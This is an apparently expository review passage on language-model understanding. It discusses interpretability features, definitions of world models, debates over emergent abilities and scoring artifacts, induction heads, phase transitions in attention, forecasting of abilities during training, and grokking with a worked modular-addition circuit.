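Conceptual understanding requires a feature that responds to a thing however it is described, responds most strongly to that thing alone, and affects what the model does. Anthropic researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet that met these conditions. It responded to the bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the bridge.

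State-of-the-world understanding requires a network to link its features in ways that match the facts. Some links are fixed in the weights, so activating the "Marie Curie" feature also activates the "physicist" feature. Others have to change as the network processes more input. Othello-GPT, for example, is a small network that keeps an internal record of a game board and updates it with each move. Editing such a record should change the output to match the edited state.

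Principled understanding requires a compact circuit that replaces a list of separate cases and gives the right answer for every case, including those not in the model's training data. The main example is a small network that learned to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock.

A follower of Bender and Koller can accept all these findings and still deny that the model understands anything, on the grounds that nothing links its features to the outside world. Beckmann and Queloz offer a partial answer, taken from the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière. On this view, training keeps an internal state because it improves the model's predictions, and this history gives the state a function. If its function is to represent the bridge, then activating it for something else is an error. Whether such a history is enough to make a state *about* the bridge is a philosophical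 question that no experiment on the model would settle.

Beckmann and Queloz also stress that a model that reaches the top tier keeps its simpler mechanisms. They describe a "motley mix" of memorised text, shallow heuristics and general circuits that run in parallel on the same input, with little central control. The better mechanism does not always determine the answer. In studies of syllogisms, researchers found a circuit that follows logical form, but models were still less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions. Some apples are institutions" than an equally valid argument about apples and fruit, because mechanisms that respond to how plausible the content is outweighed the circuit. A model can therefore contain a good circuit without relying on it for a given answer, so a wrong answer does not show that the circuit is missing.

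### A definition of a world model

The middle tier refers to an internal model of the world, a phrase people use loosely. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) define it precisely. They think asking whether a network "understands" its input invites confusion, and instead ask whether its computation passes through a simplified copy of whatever produced its data.

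Two lamps illustrate the definition. Both start off, and each has its own switch that toggles it. A log lists the presses as L or R and ends with "same" or "different", depending on whether the lamps match. After L R L, the left lamp is off and the right lamp is on, so the log ends with "different". A network trained only on such logs learns to predict the last word.

A candidate world model is a pair of numbers, one for each lamp, with 1 for on and 0 for off. The network contains this model if, for every history w of the lamps,

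φ(w) = g(f(α(w)))

α turns the history into a list of presses, f is the part of the network that turns the list into activations, and g reads the two numbers from the activations. On the other side, φ takes the history and keeps only the current state of the lamps. Both g and φ must be simple. For g, this usually means a weighted sum, as in a linear probe. Without that limit, g could work out the state of the lamps from a stored copy of the list, and we would learn nothing about the network from the result.

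Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial cases. The world model must be *learned*, meaning that no equally simple function can read it directly from the input. The lamp example meets this condition because a weighted sum of the presses can't track the left lamp. If the sum correctly gives 0 after R R, 1 after L R and 1 after R L, it must give 2 after L L, when the lamp is off and the correct value is 0. The example would fail the condition if the log included the state of both lamps after every press, because the network could copy it.

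Counts of which words appear together already contain a rough linear map of relations such as country and capital. Researchers who find geography in a language model's activations with a linear probe have therefore not yet shown that the network computed that structure rather than picking it up from the word counts. This is also a problem for the octopus argument, because it means that plain word statistics contain a good deal of information about the world.

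The world model must also be *emergent*, meaning that no equally simple function can read it from the output. The term does not refer here to abilities that appear suddenly. The lamp example also meets this requirement, because "same" could mean that both lamps are on or both are off. If the task were to name the lit lamps, the output would already give their state, so finding it inside the network should not be surprising.

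Finally, a *causal* world model is one that the rest of the network uses. If researchers edit the activations to represent the left lamp as off instead of on, the network's prediction should switch between "same" and "different".

A network could also get every answer right without tracking either lamp. Each press switches the answer between "same" and "different", so the network only needs to track whether the total number of presses is odd. Researchers could distinguish the two networks with a probe for the left lamp, but not by their test scores. The single number in the second network would not count as an emergent world model either, because it can be worked out from the answer. Li and colleagues similarly note that a program could predict every next tic-tac-toe board from a lookup table, and that it would be unhelpful to say such a program has a model of the game.

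Real networks rarely meet the conditions exactly. In 2017, researchers found that a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews had a neuron that tracked the reviewer's sentiment. They could make the network write positive or negative reviews by fixing the neuron's value. Li and colleagues count this as a causal world model but an incomplete one, since sentiment does not determine the next character. For general-purpose systems, they expect to find at most *local* world models, which work only for some kinds of input. Their definition also leaves out actions and their results, so a network could satisfy it and still be unable to plan.

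### Four contrasts to test separately

Someone who says a model differs in kind from a pattern matcher may be drawing any of four contrasts, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

A model that has memorised its answers depends on stored training cases, while a general procedure also works on other cases. Researchers can find out which a model uses for a task by testing it on cases that were kept out of training and can't be answered from a near copy in the training data. With access to the weights, they can also remove whatever stores individual cases. Beckmann and Queloz describe a study by Merullo and colleagues that looked for weights that matter a lot for a few inputs but hardly at all on average. Removing these weights suppressed word-for-word recitation and answers from memory but largely spared logical reasoning. The same model was both memorising and using general procedures,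 which suggests asking which it does on a given task rather than classifying the whole model.

One criterion is whether a model has learned causes or only correlations. A falling barometer is a good reason to expect a storm, but pushing the needle down will not cause one. A model that had learned only the correlation would predict a storm in both cases. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe human concepts as mental models of causes and contrast them with shortcut learning, in which a system scores well by using accidental regularities in a test. BERT did this on a test of argument comprehension. Bender and Koller report that its score fell to chance when researchers added negated versions of the items, so that certain words no longer gave away the answer.

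Barometers would make a poor test of causal knowledge because they appear so often in the training text. A better test would be to invent a system, train a model on descriptions that include interventions on some of the system's parts, and ask the model what happens after an intervention on another part. Correct answers would be evidence of causal knowledge. Editing activations, as Hao and Linzen did, tests instead whether an internal state causes the model's output, and a state that does may still represent only a correlation in the world.

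**Graded association or rule.** A rule applies the same way to any content, while an association weakens as the content gets stranger. Researchers can test for the difference by keeping the form of a problem and varying its content, as with the apples and institutions. If accuracy stays level, the model behaves as if it follows a rule. If accuracy drops, researchers can disable the mechanisms that respond to plausibility and check whether accuracy becomes level. That result would mean the model has the rule but does not always apply it.

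Some linguists would not expect a clean result even in people. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to commentaries on language models and linguistics, treats linguistic theory as a high-level account of something messy and fuzzy, in brains as well as in models. On this view, a rule can be a real pattern and explain behaviour without matching any single mechanism.

**Automatic or deliberate.** People do some things without being able to say how, such as choosing "are" after "keys". They can hold other things in mind, report them, use them for a new purpose and change their approach. A model would show the same division if it could report some of its internal states and use them for many different tasks, and if disabling those states damaged these tasks but left routine ones such as grammar intact. The global-workspace paper that Barez and colleagues cite applies a test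 of this kind to the J-space, the set of activations that can be formed by combining a small number of Jacobian-lens directions.

A model could write out what looks like deliberation but reach its answer another way. Researchers can test this by changing a step in the text and seeing whether the answer changes with it. If it does, the answer depends at least partly on the written steps. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that imitating a human reasoning process can be a valid form of reasoning, even if the model does not fully understand the concepts involved. That seems right for judging whether an argument is sound, though it leaves open how much control the model has over its reasoning.

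### Are people statistical learners too?

The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, object that the parrot argument would also show that people understand nothing, since human cognition too involves a great deal of pattern recognition and statistical learning.

Sceptics can reply that people learn from much more than the forms of language. Bender and Koller cite a report that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and an experiment in which infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from a person in the room but not from recordings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, points to bodily interaction with the environment and to practices governed by shared norms. This is good evidence that children and models learn differently, but weaker evidence that they end up with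 different internal structures, because two learners can arrive at similar structures from different data.

Beckmann and Queloz accept that people also rely on shortcuts and parallel processes, but reply that people can override them and look for a few principles that explain many facts. In their later paper, they add that human abilities tend to go together. If someone can explain how a thing works, we can usually expect them to predict what it will do and find out what is wrong with it. It is risky to assume the same of current models. Both differences are matters of degree, and better training might reduce them.

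The overview also separates the claim that cognition has a computational description from the claim that developers can recreate it by scaling up machine learning. The first could be true even if the second is false. This distinction concerns what scaling can achieve and doesn't establish what mechanisms an existing model has. In a February lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, Bender (2026) listed the "computational metaphor" among the ways in which work on AI dehumanises people. That may be a reason to be careful with the comparison, but it isn't evidence that the comparison is false.

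Goldstein and Levinstein's objection shows that "it understands nothing" does not follow from "it learned statistics". It does not undermine the four contrasts, because they also apply within human learning. A child who has memorised the multiplication table and a child who can multiply any two numbers both learned from examples, but a teacher can tell them apart by asking for 17 times 23. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) takes a similar position and examines the conditions under which statistical learning produces more abstract behaviour in people and in machines.

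Keller and Eisenmann conclude that it is premature to dismiss the possibility that models understand. They blame such dismissals on the mistake about simple objectives and on the habit of treating cognition as all or nothing. One of their examples is a psychological test in which a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and is expected to believe the label. When Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5, which had passed the original test, failed to recognise that the person would see the popcorn. Ullman concluded that models probably have no theory of mind, the ability to track what others believe. Pi and colleagues later found that many such errors went away when the prompt spelled out what a transparent bag lets people see, which suggests that at least part of the problem was what the model knew about bags.

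If cognition comes in degrees, no single success or failure can prove that a model fully has an ability or completely lacks it. Keller and Eisenmann are right that critics should not pick out failures and explain away every success. But failures still deserve close study, because when a model has both a sound circuit and a shallow heuristic for the same task, a wrong answer is often the best clue to which one it used.

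## When abilities appear during training and with scale

Even very small Pythia models learned subject-verb agreement abruptly, but the test used a strict score, which can make gradual progress look sudden. The jump therefore does not necessarily show that a model stopped matching patterns and started following a rule. Since 2022, researchers have argued about whether such jumps come from the scoring, first in comparisons of small and large models and more recently within single training runs.

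### Jumps with model size

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. They collected dozens of cases from published tests and plotted the scores against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Typically the score stays near random guessing across several model sizes and then climbs steeply. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and similar sums until they reached 13 billion parameters (weights). On an exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did clearly better.

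Even the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause and suggested a different design. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without those changes. Extending the curve for the smaller models would not have predicted this, because that curve was flat.

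Wei and colleagues say better training data could lower the model size at which an ability appears. Larger models also usually get more compute, so the effects of size and compute can't be separated in the curves. On six tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved even among small models whose scores were flat, so the scores missed some progress. The group still considered scoring at best an incomplete explanation for sudden jumps in ability, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests, where no answer is partly correct.

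### How a score can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this worry into a general objection. Suppose nothing sudden happens as models grow, and each token of an answer just becomes more likely to be right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, then for an answer of L tokens

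probability that the whole answer is right ≈ p^L

With a five-token answer, this gives:

| Chance that each token is right (p) | Chance that all five are right (p^5) | Average number of wrong tokens, 5 × (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

If these are three models of increasing size, p rises by 0.3 and then by only 0.15, so the improvement per token is slowing, but the share of fully correct answers goes from almost nothing to more than three quarters. A short test exaggerates the effect. At p = 0.3, a model gets about one answer in 400 right, so it will usually score zero on a test with 100 questions.

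Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct them, performance improved steadily with model size instead of jumping. When they kept the strict score but used many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, relied on two scores, exact match and multiple choice. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image classifiers by counting a success only when the network labelled several images in a row correctly.

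The formula is a simplification, and Schaeffer and colleagues concede that errors are not independent. When adding numbers, for instance, one missed carry can spoil several digits. But the formula explains how a score can stay near zero and then rise sharply while the model improves smoothly. It doesn't explain why p rises, or whether the model gets better at each digit by remembering more sums or by learning to carry.

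On multiple-choice tests, the model often has only one choice to get right, and the score is all or nothing. A small increase in the probability it gives the correct option can therefore move it from no credit to full credit, if that option overtakes a wrong one that had been ranked first. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored Google's LaMDA models on such tests with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared. For two options, the Brier score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct option.

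*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) disputes the choice of the Brier score, because it can improve when a model has learned nothing about the questions. If the answer is A half the time and B half the time, a model that always gives A a probability of 0.9 averages 0.41, and a model that always gives both options 0.5 averages 0.25. Lower is better, so the second model scores much better, even though neither model's predictions depend on the question. A smooth Brier curve could therefore hide a sudden improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones.

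The objection weakens many of the original examples but does not rule out emergence, as Schaeffer and colleagues themselves acknowledge. A strict score can also be the right one for a practical purpose, since a sum with one wrong digit may be useless. But a jump is more convincing evidence about what happens inside a model when it appears in a continuous measure. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of score explains some reported cases but not all, because researchers have seen sharp changes in continuous measures during single training runs. The best-studied of these changes involves a mechanism called an induction head.

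### Induction heads

An **induction head** is an attention head that continues a sequence by finding an earlier place where the same thing came up. Take a text of the form A B … A, where A might be "Durs" and B "ley", the two halves of a surname. The second time "Durs" appears, a model can predict "ley" in four steps:

1. At the first B, a head in an earlier layer looks one position back and adds to B's residual stream the information that the token before it was A.
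2. At the second A, the induction head, which is in a later layer, computes a query for positions that have A just before them. The key at B matches.
3. The head therefore gives B a high attention weight and copies information about B to the position of the second A.
4. This raises the probability that the next token is B.

The mechanism needs at least two layers of attention in a standard transformer, because the second step uses the first step's output. An induction head works for any A and B, whereas the table of word pairs could predict "is" after "cabinet" only because that pair was in its training sentences. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, identify these heads by showing a model a random sequence of tokens twice and checking which heads find and copy the right continuation. The heads therefore use a general procedure, although a very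 simple one, rather than memorised answers.

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic followed 34 transformers through training to study in-context learning, a model's ability to make better predictions as it reads more of a text. They measured it by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. This difference was less than 0.15 early in training, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same short period, which for the large models was perhaps the first 1–2% of training.

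This jump can't be an artifact of strict scoring, because it was measured in loss, which is continuous. It was large enough to appear as a bump in the overall loss curve, whereas the effect of learning an ability such as arithmetic would be too small to see there. It also had little to do with model size, since models with two or more layers ended up with about the same difference regardless of how large they were.

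The group looked at the opening of *Harry Potter* to see what had changed. After the transition, models were better at finishing "The Dursleys", a name that the passage repeats. They were worse at the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then and they predicted it again.

To test whether induction heads cause in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that the key at each position could include information from the previous token, which makes the first of the two heads unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models, which otherwise never learn much from context, learned much more from it, and deeper models began learning from context earlier in training. Removing induction heads from small models without MLP layers eliminated almost all their in-context learning. The group did no removal experiments on the largest models and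 had only about 15 checkpoints for each. The evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models is therefore much weaker, and the group describes it as correlational.

### Random timing and sparse attention

Olsson's group studied one transition that happened at about the same time in many models. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether other abilities appear as regularly in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size that differed only in their random starting point. For each task, they used a single prompt and looked for the first checkpoint where the model's most probable next token was correct.

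On one task, repeating a string of digits, all ten runs at 160 million and 410 million parameters succeeded, but some runs at smaller sizes never did. The successful runs learned the task at very different times, with larger models learning it earlier on average. This suggests another way to read the curves that Wei and colleagues collected. If an ability appears in some runs at one size and in every run at a larger size, someone who trains a single model of each size may see a sharp threshold when the chance of success is actually rising with size.

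The probability of the correct token, a continuous measure, also jumped from one checkpoint to the next. To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first successful checkpoint with the one before it. They ran the prompt through the later model and recorded each head's attention pattern. Then they ran the prompt through the earlier model, replacing one head's pattern at a time with the recorded one, and picked the 16 heads for which this raised the probability of the correct token most. Replacing all 16 patterns at once recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints, and replacing fewer recovered less.

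This transplant carried over only the attention weights. The earlier model still used its own values, so it must already have been able to do most of the task once its heads attended to the right tokens. In the repetition task, the heads they examined went from attending almost evenly to all tokens to attending to the previous token or the token to copy, much as in an induction head. In another task, the model had to name the person John gives something to. One head put considerable weight on "John" before the change and most of its weight on "Mary" afterwards.

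The number 16 deserves some caution. The group chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt it then used to show the effect. When it compared different prompts for the copying task in the largest model, two prompts shared on average six of their 16 heads, compared with the one or two expected by chance. This is good evidence that the prompts share some machinery, but the machinery is clearly not identical. The models also began to succeed on different prompts for the same task at different points in training, so a score averaged over many prompts would rise more gradually than the single-prompt curves. An "abrupt" change could have taken up to 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, because the later Pythia checkpoints are that far apart.

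Baherwani and colleagues think these attention patterns appear suddenly because they are hard to find. They tested this by training small transformers on artificial tasks for which they knew the correct pattern. In one task, each output bit depended on a few of the input bits, and the network had to learn which. The loss stayed flat for long periods and fell sharply each time the network found another part of the pattern. With longer inputs, the network could fail to learn the same kind of task in 10,000 steps. In one case where it had made almost no progress by then, it learned the task in under 1,000 steps once the researchers nudged its attention towards the right positions.

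More attention heads also helped, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the pattern. That would explain why larger models acquire these abilities sooner and more reliably. However, the group's language models all have fewer than a billion parameters, and repeating digits is much simpler than solving a mathematical problem.

### Two transitions in larger models

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, found that attention does not settle all at once during training. Xu examined ten checkpoints each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion for any given token. Besides induction heads, Xu tracked attention sinks, which are heads that put most of their weight on the first token of a text regardless of its content.

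| Model | Induction heads present by | Half of all heads are sinks by |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 23 billion tokens | 264 billion tokens |
| OLMoE | 20 billion tokens | 419 billion tokens |

In these two models, the transitions were separated by a factor of roughly 10 to 20 in training tokens. The gap may be larger for OLMoE, because its earliest public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens. The share of sinks jumped from 7% to 70% between neighbouring checkpoints in OLMo, while it rose gradually in Pythia and OLMoE. The jump in OLMo happened somewhere within a span of 147 billion training tokens, so it may have been less sudden than it looks.

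Xu also found that the set of heads performing induction changes after the ability appears. The sets at formation and at the end of training overlapped by only about a third. Some of the early heads became attention sinks, and removing them no longer mattered for induction. Others began finding earlier copies of the current token, a related task, and the model still depended on them. The agreement heads in Pythia-1b showed a similar turnover.

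### Why a change might be abrupt

Barez and colleagues describe one explanation for how the overall loss can fall smoothly even if abilities arrive in jumps. In this explanation, the quantisation model, a network learns many separate skills, each of them suddenly. Some skills are needed more often in the training text than others, so the network learns them at different times and averaging smooths out the jumps. A small transition can therefore go unnoticed if researchers only look at the loss. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a small model to write one character at a time and found a turning point in its vocabulary that did not appear in the loss. This leaves open why a network would learn a single skill suddenly.

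In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically when the first half of the induction mechanism appears, the head that copies information from the previous token. Their network has a single attention layer and learns to output, at each position, the token just before it. Their Bayesian theory assigns a probability to every possible attention pattern given the training data. A pattern is more probable if it fits the data well and if many different settings of the weights would produce it. With enough data, the most probable pattern changes from attending equally to every token to copying from the previous position.

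Whether the network moves abruptly from equal attention to copying depends on how it turns attention scores into weights. Standard transformers use softmax, a function that makes the weights sum to one. With softmax, equal attention and copying are like two valleys with a ridge between them. The copying valley deepens as the amount of data grows, and when it becomes the lower of the two, the most probable pattern jumps across. In the group's main example, this happened at about 300 training sequences. Physicists call such a jump a first-order phase transition, as when water freezes. With linear attention, a variant without softmax, the network first learns to attend to everything equally and then moves gradually towards copying.

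The theory also predicts how much data the jump requires. For sequences of length L with softmax attention, the amount grows roughly as

L × (ln L)²

so doubling the length more than doubles the data needed. This fits Baherwani and colleagues' finding that longer inputs make attention patterns harder to learn. Networks trained in the ordinary way matched the predictions closely, but they had only one layer and saw random tokens. The jump is also between networks trained on different amounts of data, which is not quite the same as a jump between two moments in one training run.

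Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, look for the cause of emergence in the structure of the data. They trained transformers on an artificial language and gave them narrower tasks that used its sentences. Performance on those tasks began to improve suddenly once a model had learned the language's grammar and its context-dependent rules. The group therefore proposes defining emergence as sudden progress on narrow tasks caused by learning something general about how the data was generated. This definition is more demanding than Wei and colleagues', which is based only on scores.

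Percolation is the mathematics of how connections spread through a network. If links are added at random between people and clubs, only small, separate groups form at first. Past a certain density of links, one huge connected group forms suddenly, although each new link is no different from those before it. Lubana and colleagues treat learning as a similar process, in which many small, similar steps can add up to a sudden change. Their model predicts how the point of emergence moves when they change the regularities in the language. The model would be much harder to test on natural language, which has no such neat list of rules.

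### Can anyone forecast an ability?

Lavie and colleagues argue that if the change in attention is a true first-order transition, there is no warning signal before it. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, reports that in small models one can predict when induction will appear in each training run. The two results are compatible because they concern different halves of the mechanism. Lavie's group studies how the previous-token head forms. Howe uses that head, once it has formed, as a sign that the induction head will follow, so the forecast gives no warning of the previous-token head itself.

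Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, with identical settings but different random starting points. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. An alarm triggered when the previous-token head reached a set strength, a median of 975 steps before induction. The order of the alarms closely matched the order in which induction appeared (rank correlation 0.977). A rule based on the training loss matched that order equally well but gave only about 50 steps of warning, when the change was practically under way.

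Howe also trained models that could not learn induction, to test whether the forecasting rule gave false alarms. Some were trained on text without repetition, and others had only one layer. In the later tests, Howe publicly committed to the forecasting rule before training the new models.

| Test | Induction appeared in the forecast window | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Same settings, runs not used to set the window | 15 of 15 | None in 15 models |
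| Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | None in 3 models |
| Different artificial language | 9 of 10 | None in 3 models |
| New learning rate, revised rule | 5 of 5 | None |

The last test needed a revised rule because the original, which forecast induction a fixed number of steps after the alarm, had failed. Halving either the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) or the batch size (how much text goes into an update) more than doubled the wait between alarm and induction. Howe then noticed that the alarm came about 84% of the way to induction in all the settings tried so far. The new rule multiplies the alarm's step number by about 1.19, so if the alarm comes at step 5,000, induction is forecast at roughly step 5,950.

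Howe also designed a language to defeat the alarm. In this language, looking at the previous token helps even when there is nothing to repeat, so the first head forms whether or not induction can follow. The alarm went off in all ten models that could not learn induction. Requiring an early improvement in the model's behaviour as well as the head reduced false alarms to zero out of ten. Across all the experiments, the appropriate version of the alarm gave no false alarms in 33 models, though with so few models the true rate could still be as high as about 9%.

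This method has not yet been extended to large models, and Howe lists its use there as "not established". It requires a known precursor, and nobody knows one for most of the abilities that worry people. It also requires many training runs for calibration, including some in which the ability cannot form. A company usually trains its largest model only once. Public checkpoints from Pythia and two generations of OLMo show the previous-token head forming before induction, which suggests that this order is not limited to toy models. But these checkpoints can't show whether the forecast would work for each run. In the Pythia models that Howe examined, induction appeared at the same saved checkpoint, so there was no difference in timing to predict.

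Snell and others, whose work Barez and colleagues describe, took a separate approach to predicting what larger models will do. They found that fine-tuning a model on a task makes the ability appear at a smaller scale than it otherwise would. By measuring how far this threshold moves with more fine-tuning data, they could predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. Their method is useful for planning the next model, but it is little help in predicting when an ability will appear during a training run. Barez and colleagues judge that most evidence for early warning is still retrospective, because researchers found the signal only after they knew what had happened.

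### Sudden change and change in kind

A model's score can jump without the model starting to process information in a different way. The arithmetic of p^5 is one reason, and another is that even a real jump in behaviour may come from parts that change slowly. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which many attention heads gradually became better at induction and their contributions added up to a sharp transition. Processing can also change without a visible jump, as in Pythia-1b, where the scores alone would not have revealed that the model had begun using different heads for agreement.

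Induction heads provide better evidence for a change in kind, because researchers know what the model did before and after they formed. At first it relied mostly on how often tokens occur, and afterwards it could use a pairing that had appeared only once, a few lines earlier. This is a different computation, and it works on new material. But it is crude, as the mistake about "Mrs Potter" shows, and it doesn't require knowledge of causes or deliberate control. So a model can change in kind on one of the four contrasts without changing on the others.

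A large change in ability can also come from a small change in the network. In Baherwani and colleagues' transplant, redirecting 16 heads brought out most of an ability that the earlier checkpoint did not show. The model already had much of what it needed, which had presumably built up over the preceding steps without affecting the score. To find out whether this is also true of a more complicated skill, researchers need a task whose rules they know completely. This is one reason they study grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to get new ones right.

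## Small models trained on tasks whose rules are known

The rules of addition and board games are short and exact, so researchers can check whether a small network trained on these tasks learned the rules or something that only gives the same answers most of the time. When they find a circuit for grammar in a language model, they have no complete set of rules to compare it with, because nobody has written down all the rules of English.

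### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on a task much like filling in the blanks of a multiplication table. The network is trained on equations of the form a ∘ b = c, where ∘ might stand for addition or division. Each number is represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the network can learn that 5 comes after 4 only from the equations.

Many of the tasks use modular (clock-like) arithmetic. For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2, the remainder after dividing 9 by 7. In one run, the group trained a network on half of all the division problems modulo 97. The network got nearly all of these right within 1,000 training steps, but it did little better than guessing on the other half for the first 100,000 steps. Then it began to improve on them, and after close to a million steps it got almost all of them right.

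The group called this late improvement grokking. According to Beckmann and Queloz, one of the researchers discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday. The two philosophers count it as evidence against the view that networks only collect surface statistics, because a network typically becomes simpler, by several measures, as it starts getting new cases right. The network seems to replace a long list of examples with something more compact.

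A late jump in performance on new data does not by itself show that a network has discovered an algorithm. To show that, researchers have to find the algorithm in the weights. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. They attribute grokking to the overall size of the weights, because a network with large weights can fit its training data and still do badly on new data. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking even in linear regression, which fits a straight line to data.

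Some of Power and colleagues' networks only memorised their training examples. With x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they failed on new cases even after training on 95% of the table. On other tasks, the amount of data mainly affected how long learning took. For one task, combining permutations, the networks needed roughly 25–30% of the table to learn in a reasonable time. In that range, each 1% of data removed increased the median learning time by 40–50%.

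### Addition with waves

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how one such network adds. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the sums modulo 113. The algorithm they found uses waves with frequencies w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number, and it has four steps:

1. Turn a into the pair cos(wa), sin(wa), and do the same with b. This places each number on a circle.
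2. Combine the pairs with two identities from school trigonometry:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. Give each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a+b−c)).
4. Add up the scores from several frequencies and choose the answer with the highest total.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at an angle of zero and again after every full turn, so the score is highest when c equals a + b or differs from it by a multiple of the modulus.

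Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, with k = 1. Each number is now a seventh of a turn from the next, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 is at 257.1 degrees, where the cosine is −0.22 and the sine is −0.97. The number 4 is at 205.7 degrees, where they are −0.90 and −0.43. The first identity gives

(−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22

and the second gives about 0.97. These are the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees, which is the position of the number 2. The scores for all seven answers are:

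| Answer c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to pick the right answer, but 1 and 3 score fairly close to it. The second frequency widens the gap, because waves of different frequencies peak together only at the correct answer. The wider gap matters much more with 113 numbers on the circle, where a single wave gives the right answer a score of 1 and the next-highest answers 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

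### Evidence for the algorithm

Any correct method of adding would give the same answers, so Nanda and colleagues examined the network's weights and activations to test whether it used this one. The vectors the network had learned for its 113 numbers consisted almost entirely of waves at six of the 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of those six. Of the 512 neurons, 433 responded mostly to a single frequency. A weighted sum of the five predicted waves accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores the network gave to possible answers.

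The group also tested this explanation by removing parts of the neurons' activations. The algorithm implies that the last part of the network should use only ten directions in those activations, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. When the group removed those ten, the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the loss of about 4.73 from giving all 113 answers the same probability. When the group kept those ten and removed everything else, the loss fell by half. This is strong evidence, because it means that what the explanation left out was slightly harming the network's performance.

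Once they knew the algorithm, they could look for it in earlier checkpoints. They measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on its training sums without them. By these measures, training had three phases:

- Until epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training sums), the network memorised. Removing the five frequencies did not hurt it.
- From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, it came to depend more and more on the waves, even for sums it had already memorised. Its loss on new sums hardly changed.
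- From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the memorised answers faded, and performance on new sums suddenly improved.

The jump therefore came after the network had built most of the mechanism. Someone watching only the test score would have dated the change thousands of epochs too late. Nanda and colleagues attribute the last two phases to weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step. The waves solve the task with smaller weights than a list of memorised sums, so weight decay favours them.

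Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar constraint. But the million-step run by Power and colleagues used no weight decay, so weight decay can't be necessary in every set-up. One proposal is that instabilities in the training algorithm sometimes have a similar effect.

### One algorithm or several?

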